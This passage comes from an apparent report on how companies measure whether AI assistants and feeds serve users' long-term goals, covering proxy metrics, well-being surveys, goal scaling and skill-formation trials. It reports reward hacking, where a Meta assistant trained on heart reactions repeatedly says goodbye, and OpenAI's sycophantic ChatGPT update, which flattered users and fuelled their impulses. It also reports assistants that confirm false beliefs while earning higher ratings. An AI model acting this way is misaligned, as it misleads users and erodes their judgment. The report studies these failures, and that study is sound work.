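Setting the discount factor to 1 would restore the weight of later results, but it would still be hard to work out which earlier actions produced them, a problem called credit assignment. If Ruth sees forty items a day, she sees 43,800 in three years, and how well she speaks Finnish at the end is the only result to trace back to them. Suppose one grammar video raises a learner's chance of fluency after three years from 20% to 20.1%. To detect that reliably, a company would need about 2.5 million learners who saw the video, as many who did not, and three years of waiting. If a new thumbnail raises the chance of a click from 10% to 12%, the company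 can detect it the same day with about 4,000 people in each group.

Anderson and colleagues argue that this difference drives assistants' behavior. The longer an outcome takes to appear, the sparser and noisier the feedback becomes, and training moves toward whatever signal is plentiful. In their view, that signal favors responses that soothe people, accept their account of events and keep the conversation going. They support the first part of this argument with research on reinforcement learning. The claim about keeping conversations going is less certain, because an experiment at Meta produced the opposite behavior.

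### Why companies pick fast signals

Someone has to choose the signal before training starts. Companies usually judge product changes with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions. The outcome a company ultimately wants, such as retention or sales, is often called its north star metric. According to *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), companies can often observe this outcome, but everyday experiments are too small to detect effects on it. Companies instead use a more sensitive proxy, such as engagement.

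*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes long-term "north star" metrics as noisy and slow to react, and compares short-term proxies with long-term results across 554 A/B tests. Its scoring rule rewards a proxy for sensitivity, meaning how often it moves enough for a test to detect, and for moving in the same direction as the long-term metric. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that these aims conflict, since more sensitive proxies were worse at detecting movement in the long-term metric. A team that always prefers the metric that gives a clear answer soonest will therefore tend to pick one that is worse at detecting long-term change. However, how well short-term results predict long-term ones varies between products, as later industry evidence shows, and the north star metrics in these papers measure business outcomes.

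*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta chose a feedback signal for training its assistant. The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They picked the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, but at Meta's scale that is plenty. The evidence on long-term satisfaction extended only to a new user's second week. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of responses the user marked with a heart went with 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. The team also considered using retention itself as a signal, but warned that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

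They trained a model to predict Love reactions and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the assistant on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
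| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. It came from the assistant becoming more cheerful and starting to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without providing what it was supposed to stand for.

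Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Anderson and colleagues would have expected an assistant trained on approval to prolong the conversation, but these versions cut it short. The direction of the error depends on the signal, so a designer cannot assume that every short-term metric produces an assistant that prolongs conversations. Han and colleagues concluded that Love reactions used alone would overemphasize positive tone, and they preferred the version that gave those reactions less weight.

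### What users rate highly

The Meta experiment shows a signal that rewards the wrong style. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something more serious, which is whether users give good ratings to conversations that risk weakening their own judgment. The team, from Anthropic and two other institutions, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for three risks:

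- The user may come to believe something false, for example because the assistant confirms that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- The user may hand over a moral judgment, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer.
- The user may hand over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a message to a partner exactly as the assistant wrote it.

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, over 95% were within one level. Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in some subjects, reaching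 about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe level were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. This pattern held across subjects.

The team also looked for signs in the text that harm had already occurred, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message the assistant wrote. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that was not theirs, but above average when users had come to hold false beliefs. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they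 regret something are unlikely to press thumbs up. The high ratings are more worrying for anyone who trains on ratings, because people who don't know they have been misled cannot report it, and collecting more ratings from them will not help.

The study has other limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful response. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may differ from other users and probably rate the best and worst conversations most often. The study also counts only some of the losses that matter over a lifetime. It does not count losing a skill as harmful in itself, and gives the example of someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. It would record no harm if Ruth let a translation app replace her Finnish and never minded.

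Companies rarely train an assistant on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so high ratings do not automatically make it worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, the intermediate model that scores an assistant's responses during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 responses to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more responses gives the reward model's scores more influence, but the share of selected responses that took over the user's judgment changed little as the number of responses grew. The reward model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not favor such responses as users apparently did, but it gave little protection against them either. The AI model that graded the responses was inconsistent, so the study could have missed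 a small effect.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT using an extra reward based on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined this reward with other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts do not justify) in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

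Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. Because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, it had to weigh those impressions against the favorable test results, and it decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

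OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, but the company said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The failure of the A/B test is more instructive for builders. The test measured user approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to win, so it was poorly suited to detecting that the model was winning approval in the wrong way. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious. If an assistant slowly made people worse at repairing friendships, there would be no such obvious sign, and finding out whether any assistant does this takes randomized trials.

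### Where immediate signals work

Clicks and ratings can still be useful. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the calculus tutorial with the most views might simply be the best one. In their model, maximizing engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose that moreishness p never exceeds 0.05 and that every kind of content has an average value within 0.02 of 1.5. A user who could gain about 5 from the best ten-item session then loses at most about 0.5 if the company maximizes session length instead.

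A company can survey people after sessions of different lengths to learn whether they stay because they value the content or because they find it hard to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest relying less on engagement if the changes that raise it tend to lower reported satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming, and the company might help people stop. These surveys can detect regret about an evening, but they come too early to detect the loss of a skill.

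Users' own signals also have an advantage over paid raters' judgments. Han and colleagues argue that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. Ignoring what users say they like would replace one proxy with another and give users less influence.

For many requests, a correct response provides its full benefit immediately. This is true when Ruth asks for the Finnish word for "harbor" or the date of a flood in her port's history, provided that she can check the answer. Code is similar, because people can run it. In the study of Claude, software development made up about 40% of conversations and had almost none of the risks to judgment.

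Even with code, the same thumbs up can follow different outcomes. A shop owner who needs a script by noon has what they wanted once it runs. A student who wants to learn programming may be just as pleased with the script, but the rating will not show whether they could write the next one alone.

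## Choosing a measure for goods that take years

Clicks and thumbs ratings cannot show a company whether that student could write the next script alone, or whether Ruth's Finnish is improving. Psychologists, doctors and policy groups have developed several ways to collect the evidence it needs, from one-line questions about mood to a scoring system for goals that people choose themselves. Some cover longer periods, which helps with the horizon problem, and some record more than feelings, which helps with the content problem. All become less reliable once a company trains a system to raise the scores, so a designer also has to consider how each could be gamed.

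### Mood by the hour

A typical experience-sampling question is "How do you feel right now?" Participants in *Investigating the relationship between older adults' basic psychological need satisfaction* answered it on a scale from 1 (strongly upset) to 7 (strongly happy) over nine days.

The day reconstruction method collects similar information in one sitting. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and record what they were doing in each, who they were with and how they felt. Kahneman and four other researchers introduced it in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), where reports from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. The record of activities could also show that Ruth was now on a feed during the hour she used to spend on verbs.

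Neither method would show whether she had learned any Finnish. Both are also easy to game if the company controls the timing, since people will probably give higher ratings after a funny video than after a grammar exercise. Sending prompts at random times that the feed cannot predict makes them harder to game.

A more serious problem is that learning often feels worse than leisure at the time. Psychologists in California asked 314 undergraduates to reconstruct two days hour by hour and rate each hour for enjoyment, stress and whether it had helped them master a skill. On average, the hours they rated higher for mastery were less enjoyable and more stressful. Hours that brought them closer to friends or family were more enjoyable, as were hours spent on things they really wanted to do. A system that chose these students' activities by hourly mood would have steered them away from practice.

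The same psychologists found a different pattern when they asked another 132 students to report every evening for three days. Students who said they had gained more skill also reported more satisfaction with their days, with a correlation of 0.44, and more positive emotion. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the first compares hours within each student's day and the second compares students with one another. The psychologists also suspected that most of the skill-building hours were coursework or paid work, so practicing a hobby might feel better. Even so, a designer can't assume that hourly and daily ratings will favor the same activities.

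White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, also measured single episodes, but asked about thoughts as well as feelings. They had 625 people reconstruct a day and rate each episode, including whether the activity was worthwhile. Participants rated work low for pleasure. But it ranked first among 18 activities for reward, with time with children not far behind, according to Jarrett's (2009) summary for the British Psychological Society, *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all*. Watching television was more pleasant than average but less rewarding. Pleasure alone explained 39% of the variation in how satisfied people were with an episode, and adding reward explained another 7%.

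Asking people whether an hour was worthwhile is easy and captures something that mood ratings miss. But people may call an unpleasant task worthwhile to justify the time they spent on it. A feed could also raise the score by showing videos that only feel useful, such as language-learning tips for someone who never studies a language.

The choice of mood word also matters. In a study that followed 177 people for a week, progress on personal goals was more closely associated with contentment than with cheerfulness.

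### Whether good moods lead to success

One argument for momentary reports is that they depend little on memory, so they avoid the distortion that led people to choose the longer cold-water trial. Another is that good moods may help produce long-horizon goods. In 2005 the psychologists Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener reviewed more than two hundred papers and concluded that happiness often comes before success in work, relationships and health, as well as following from it. If that is right, a company might hope to promote these goods by raising mood.

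However, the long-term studies in that review compare happier people with less happy ones, whereas a recommender changes what one person does next. A pattern across people can be the reverse of the pattern within one person. In an invented example, Leila and Tom each have ten free hours a week and spend some of them practicing the piano.

| | Hours of practice | Mood while practicing | Mood in other hours | Average mood |
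|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Tom | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5.8 |

Leila is happier than Tom and practices more, so a survey of the two would link good moods to practice. But a feed that persuades Leila to stop practicing raises her average to 8. The review also covers experiments that put people in a good mood, but these mostly measured what people did soon afterwards, so they don't show what happens to someone whose feed keeps them cheerful for three years.

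Mood reports are still worth collecting because they can show that a product makes people miserable. But a rising mood score is weak evidence that anyone's skills or projects are advancing.

### Questions about life as a whole

Other questionnaires ask people to judge their lives more broadly, usually once or twice a year. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life." People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

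Flourishing questionnaires cover separate parts of life. The PERMA Profiler has 23 questions, answered from 0 to 10, mainly about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It includes questions about how often people achieve the important goals they set themselves and whether they get help when they need it.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's measure has twelve questions, two on each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, close relationships and financial security. One character question is about being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. The Global Flourishing Study includes these questions in its survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries. It surveys the same people each year, so researchers can study which changes in a life come before others.

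A company that uses one of these questionnaires should report each part separately. If someone's score for relationships falls by three points while the other five areas in VanderWeele's measure each rise by 0.6, the average does not change.

The questionnaires are also too general to reveal much about one skill or one book. Anderson and colleagues recommend using the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale to compare groups, alongside outcomes specific to the behavior being studied. The questionnaires still record only what people believe. If the assistant keeps finishing Ruth's chapters, she might report that she often achieves her goals. An assistant that praises her progress could raise that rating further without helping her write anything.

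Critics also suspect that people asked about their whole lives partly report their current mood. Anić and Tončić (2024), in *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, asked 98 students about their mood and satisfaction five times a day for a week. Satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.50 with positive mood and −0.38 with negative mood, so positive mood accounted for about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction. *The U-Curve of Happiness Revisited* analyzed data from 1,597 people in Germany and found that momentary happiness was strongly associated with life satisfaction, though less so among older people. Neither result proves that mood distorts the answers, since people whose lives are going well have good reason to feel happy.

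In a randomized comparison, passing moods should affect both groups about equally and so cancel out. But if one version makes sessions more fun and the company surveys users right after a session, the difference in mood will not cancel out. Surveying them on a randomly chosen day, away from the product, is safer.

Adaptation causes a different error. Anderson and colleagues point out that people get used to improvements, so a short-term rise in well-being may not last. But the good may outlast the rise. Two years after becoming fluent, Ruth might rate her life a 7 again, while still speaking Finnish at every family dinner. Someone who has lost a friend may also return to their old score without regaining the friendship. Standards can change too, as when a writer improves and judges her chapters more harshly. So a company has to ask both what people can now do and how satisfied they are.

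### Regret and stated preferences

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends starting from what people say they want. It treats the preferences users set through a platform's controls as the most robust evidence of long-term value. Ruth might choose more Finnish and less comedy, and the platform could ask her every few months whether that was still right. Only a fraction of users adopt such controls, so the institute suggests alternatives, such as looking at which accounts people choose to follow, or surveying some users and predicting how others would answer.

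These preferences show Ruth's aims but not whether she is any closer to them. A platform can also influence the preferences by hiding a control or choosing a default that suits its business.

The institute proposes surveys of regret and loss of self-control as an outside check. If a significant number of users regret their time on a platform, its design is probably failing them. A survey might ask once a month how often people stayed longer than they meant to. The answers would help detect the moreish content that Kleinberg and colleagues described.

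Regret surveys, like thumbs ratings, miss harm that people haven't noticed. Regret can also be misplaced, as when a learner in the worst month of a course wishes they had never enrolled. A company could easily lower its regret score by congratulating users on spending their time well, which is one reason to have an outside organization run the survey.

### Scoring progress on a person's own goals

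Goal attainment scaling was a response to the weakness of general questionnaires. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) came out of a mental health center in Minneapolis whose outpatients ranged from teenagers to people of eighty. "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" clinicians objected, referring to a standard personality test. Giving every patient the same test meant judging some on matters irrelevant to their problems.

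Kiresuk and Sherman instead gave each patient a personal scale. Before treatment, staff chose the patient's goals and described possible outcomes for each, scored from −2 (the worst result they thought likely) through 0 (the most likely) to +2 (the best they thought likely). After a fixed period, such as a year, someone not involved in the treatment checked which outcome the patient had reached.

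Ruth's scales for the next twelve months might look like this:

| Score | Finnish conversation without an app or English | Chapters she has drafted herself | Months with a long talk with her friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Under 1 minute | 0 | 0–2 |
| −1 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 3–5 |
| 0 | 5–9 minutes | 2 | 6–8 |
| +1 | 10–19 minutes | 3 | 9–10 |
| +2 | 20 minutes or more | 4 or more | 11–12 |

Each column varies only one thing and leaves no gaps between levels, as Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, recommend. Suppose that a year later Ruth can talk for twelve minutes, has drafted three chapters and has had a long talk with her friend in seven of the months. She scores +1, +1 and 0. The formula combines the scores:

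T = 50 + 10 × Σwᵢxᵢ / √[(1 − ρ) × Σwᵢ² + ρ × (Σwᵢ)²]

Here xᵢ is the score on goal i, wᵢ is the weight given to that goal, and ρ is the expected correlation between goals, usually set at 0.3. The square root is the standard deviation of the weighted total, assuming that each goal's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by it puts people with different numbers of goals on the same scale, on which 50 means progress as expected and 10 points is one standard deviation. With equal weights of 1, Ruth's result is

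T = 50 + 10 × 2 / √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = 50 + 20 / √4.8 ≈ 59.1

The choice of ρ changes her score modestly, from 61.5 if the goals are unrelated (ρ = 0) to 56.7 if they always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1). The score is lower at ρ = 1 because two successes are then hardly more surprising than one.

The weights given to goals can also affect the score. Turner-Stokes, in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, describes a woman who had had a stroke. Her pain fell further than expected, her sleep and her ability to dress herself improved as expected, and she was still not driving. Her score was 53.1 when the goals were weighted by importance and difficulty, and 50 with equal weights. Weighting by difficulty also means that missing a hard goal lowers the score more than missing an easy one, an effect that King's College London, which publishes a simplified version of the method,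 calls "perverse." Turner-Stokes considers equal weights adequate.

The woman in that example was not driving because her adapted car had not arrived, but she still scored −1 on that goal. The method measures what happened, regardless of the cause. To learn whether an assistant helped Ruth, a company would have to compare people who had the assistant with similar people who did not.

### How to keep goals honest

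The obvious way to game goal attainment scaling is to set easy goals. If Ruth's assistant helps write her scales, it could raise her score by persuading her that two minutes of Finnish is a sensible target. Turner-Stokes suggests checking the average across many people. If it is well above 50, the goals were probably too cautious, and if it is well below, they were too ambitious. For a company testing a product, though, a high average could also mean the product works.

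Random assignment separates those explanations. Kiresuk and Sherman had staff set patients' goals before randomly assigning them to treatments, so the goals should be about equally easy in both groups, and a difference between the groups can still be evidence about the treatments. They also preferred that therapists not know the chosen goals, in case therapists worked on those and neglected everything else. An assistant needs to know Ruth's goals to be of much use to her, but a company could tell it the goals and withhold the scoring levels.

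The mobile-health trial reported in *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* used this order. A trained coordinator helped each participant define one goal on the five-level scale before random assignment, and the researchers measured progress three months later.

People's goals also change, and over several years they probably should. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues mention a patient whose goal is to walk to the bakery but who starts baking bread at home, and another who aims for adapted employment but enrolls at a university. A rigid scale would record both as failures. Users should be able to revise their goals, but the company should keep the old version and the date of the change. Otherwise, the company could hide any failure by revising the goal afterwards.

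Bard-Pondarré and colleagues also warn that a figure such as 59.1 looks more exact than it is. The step from two chapters to three may be much harder than the step from five minutes of conversation to ten, yet both add one point. They cite a review of children's rehabilitation research in which goal scaling scored an average of 4.7 out of 17 for quality. For research, they recommend measuring what people do and using raters who don't know which treatment each person received.

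Describing five levels for every goal takes time, too. Turner-Stokes's unit often defines only the expected result and decides afterwards whether the patient did better or worse than that. This shortcut agreed with the full method in 86% to 92% of cases. That may be good enough in a clinic, but a company using it would be grading its own product with descriptions it wrote after seeing the result.

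### Who writes the goals, and what happens next

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit when an AI model writes them better-formed goals than they would write themselves. They asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while others retyped word for word three goals that an AI model had drafted from their reflections. An AI judge rated how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound the goals were. The AI's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for people's own.

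People felt less committed to the AI's goals, even though those goals were better written. Two weeks later, 46.6% of people with AI-written goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 72.8% of those who had written their own. Chi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a weaker sense that the goals were theirs. People could not edit the AI's goals, so the result may not apply to an assistant that asks questions and leaves the writing to the user. It does show that the quality of a written goal can be a poor proxy for whether anyone pursues it.

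The follow-up survey took about five minutes. Participants first wrote down what they remembered of their goals, then saw the original text and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action on each. A company could ask similar questions after giving advice, repeating them at two weeks, six months and two years if the good takes that long.

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. That day, people rated the coach about half a standard deviation higher than the questionnaire. Two weeks later, average progress was 3.45 out of 7 with the coach and 3.34 with the questionnaire, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The coach did lead to more progress than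 no support, which averaged 3.02. A company that relied on the first day's ratings would have greatly overestimated the coach's advantage over the questionnaire.

First-day ratings still had a correlation of 0.30 with later progress across the whole group, so people who liked their session more tended to progress more. But the ratings were a poor guide to how much better one product was than another.

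Some checks need no follow-up. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice, scores each reply from 0 to 3 on whether it would advance the user's stated goal. A reply that comforts Ruth but contains nothing she could use to finish her chapter would get a 0 or a 1. The check is quick enough to run on every new model, and it penalizes replies that replace the user's goal with a more comfortable one. But a system could get a 3 by writing the chapter for her if she asked it to.

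Companies can also record milestones as they happen, such as a finished chapter or a first conversation without a dictionary. The AI coach for students in *GROW* (2026) combines regular check-ins with visible signs of progress toward each goal. Dated records do not depend on mood, and they accumulate even when the person is too busy or discouraged to answer surveys. But they are easy to inflate. An app can award a milestone for opening it thirty days in a row, or count a chapter as finished regardless of who wrote it. Each record should therefore include who did the work and, for a skill, a test of what the person can do without the tool.

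A count of messages or calls is a poor milestone for a relationship, because an assistant that drafts Ruth's messages could double the number she sends without making her friend feel any better understood. In *Daily well-being* (2000), the best predictors of whether people felt their need for connection had been met were meaningful talk and feeling understood and appreciated. A company should ask users about these directly, and ask their friends too if the friends agree.

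### Missing answers and private ones

Every survey's results depend on who replies. Chi and colleagues heard back from 70.6% of participants after two weeks, and Schimpf and colleagues could analyze data from 62.5% of the people they had assigned. Both teams used a research platform that recruits volunteers. A company that emails ordinary users a year later should expect a lower response rate.

Suppose a product has helped 600 of its 1,000 users and the other 400 regret using it. If 30% of the first group reply to a survey but only 10% of the second, the company receives 180 favorable answers and 40 unfavorable ones. It would conclude that the product had helped 82% of users, when it had helped 60%. Sending more invitations would not fix this, because the same kinds of people would reply. The company could instead try hard to reach everyone in a small random sample, including people who have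 stopped using the product. In both experiments, the dropout rate was similar across groups, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the raw percentages.

Useful records also tend to be intimate. In Kiresuk and Sherman's sample patient, the goals concern dependence on a mother, fear of sex, and arrests for voyeurism. A file on Ruth's friendship would also contain information about the friend, who never agreed to take part. Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement risks becoming surveillance, and they ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little as possible. They add that the alternative is to keep optimizing for engagement, which may also change people's lives in the long run without anyone checking. A company can reduce the risk by storing only the scores and leaving the goal descriptions on the user's device, but outsiders would then find it harder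 to check whether the goals were too easy.

Voluntary follow-ups make the problem of missing answers worse, so a company cannot fully solve both. For most products, a small panel of volunteers who have agreed to answer questions for several years would be more informative than a one-line survey sent to everyone. The table shows what each measure could contribute.

| Measure | How often | Skill | Project | Relationship |
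|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood reports | Several times a day for a week or two | Can mislead, since practice often lowers mood | Can mislead during difficult stretches | Some use, since time with people who matter tends to raise mood |
| Rating of whether an activity was worthwhile | With the mood reports | Whether practice seems worth the effort | Whether a day's work seems worth the effort | Whether time together felt valuable |
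| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Once or twice a year | Too general | Too general | Too general |
| Flourishing questionnaires | Once a year | Too general | Questions on reaching goals | Questions on closeness and support, answered by one side |
| Stated preferences | At the start, then every few months | Which skills the person wants to have themselves | Which parts of the work they want to do | Which relationships they want to protect |
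| Regret surveys | Monthly or less | Practice time lost to the product | Working time lost to the product | Time with others lost to the product |
| Follow-up questions | Two weeks, six months, two years | Whether the person kept practicing | Whether they acted on the plan | Whether they had the conversation, and how it went |
| Goal attainment scaling | Once a year | Strong, if someone tests the person without the tool | Strong, if the levels count only the person's own work | Useful, if the levels reflect what both people report |
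| Milestone records | As they happen | Exams passed, conversations held | Chapters finished, and who wrote them | Visits and long talks, confirmed by both people |

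## Testing the effect on skill and finished work

A yearly Finnish test and a dated list of chapters would show Ruth's progress, but not whether her assistant contributed to it. To test whether assistance has an effect, researchers give similar people different kinds of help, or none, and then compare what they can do on their own. Most of these experiments concern schoolwork, programming or short pieces of writing. AI hindered people in some of them and helped them learn in others.

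### How the test works

The aim is to measure unassisted ability, meaning what a person can do without the AI tool. A good test has four steps:

1. Test everyone without AI at the start.
2. Randomly assign people to different kinds of help, such as complete answers, hints, or feedback on their own attempts. One group gets no AI.
3. Let everyone work for a while, and record who does which parts of the work.
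4. Take the tool away and test everyone again, both immediately and after a delay. Include problems they have not seen before.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives names to the things these steps measure. People in the "stock" state already have an ability and use AI to apply it, while people in the "formation" state are still acquiring it. The same person can be in both, like an experienced programmer who is learning an unfamiliar tool. Fan then separates:

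- Z, the kind of help people are given
- A, the parts of the thinking that they actually do themselves
- Y, the immediate output, such as an essay or a working program
- K₀ and K₁, their unassisted ability before and after

The change in a person's ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Since people improve with practice whether or not they have AI, a company has to compare changes between groups:

effect of the assistant = average ΔK with it − average ΔK without it

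The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three groups of learners.

| Kind of help (Z) | Before (K₀) | Output during practice (Y) | After (K₁) | Change (ΔK) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 55 | 52 | +12 | – |
| Complete answers | 40 | 90 | 46 | +6 | −6 |
| Hints | 40 | 70 | 55 | +15 | +3 |

A company that measured only output would choose complete answers. If it also tested ability but had no comparison group, it would see a 6-point gain and might still think that complete answers had helped.

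Fan uses the term "stock–formation gap" for the difference between what companies record and what they need to know. Companies' usage data cover millions of conversations, but they show output rather than ability and come largely from skilled work. Experiments can measure ability, but they cover far fewer people.

Output and ability can move in opposite directions because some conditions that make practice harder also make learning last longer. Psychologists call these conditions desirable difficulties, and they include recalling an answer from memory and finding one's own mistakes. If Ruth tries to remember the Finnish word for "harbor" before looking it up, she will make more mistakes tonight but is more likely to know the word next month. An assistant that supplies the word immediately removes the difficulty and some of the learning.

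Other difficulties teach nothing useful. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial in which programmers learned a new code library. In the pilot, people without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to the library, so the researchers added hints about those details before the main trial.

The test also needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). That means about 29 people per group for an effect of 0.74, but 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 in everyday use, which would require thousands of students.

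### Trials in which AI held people back

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Sungu, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's four 90-minute sessions. Each had a math lesson and practice problems, followed by an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Some students practiced with their textbooks and notes, while others used either GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

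Compared with the textbook group, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam results did not differ detectably from the textbook group's. Judged by exam results, practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base but wrongly ranked GPT Base above the textbook.

GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and many students copied its mistakes. The researchers gave GPT Tutor both correct solutions and instructions to provide hints, so the trial cannot show which change prevented the harm.

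Shen and Tamkin's main trial had 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, who used Python regularly but had never used the Trio library. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could produce the complete code on request. Immediately afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group's average was about 25% lower than the other group's, a larger drop than the 17% in Turkey.

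The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more errors while programming and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them how to find them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Companies that run such tests online may find that people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. Between a quarter and a third did so in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, and the researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

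*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. In the first, everyone worked on twelve fraction problems, and some people had an assistant that had the correct solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could skip without penalty. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

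A design flaw may explain part of that gap. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The AI group therefore probably kept most of its weakest members, while the control group lost many.

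Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people, where they decided whom to exclude based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. This excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group skipped 7%, but this difference is not statistically significant.

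In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for those who had not. They also skipped more questions (8% compared with 1%), and both differences were significant. Across the three experiments, the evidence that people solve fewer questions on their own after using AI is stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

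Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these results may reflect lost practice and lower motivation more than lost skill. In both fraction experiments, about half of the gap came from skipped problems and the rest from wrong answers. One of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem, so people who had solved it themselves had an advantage that might not extend to new problems. Still, the assistant in these experiments had the right answers, so the harm in Turkey may not have come only from GPT Base's mistakes.

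In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could give up part of their bonus to have an AI reveal one piece of the answer. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group where help was expensive and 1.32 in the group where it was cheap. That order fits the idea that easy help teaches less, but the statistical evidence is weak, and final accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

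### Trials in which people learned more with AI

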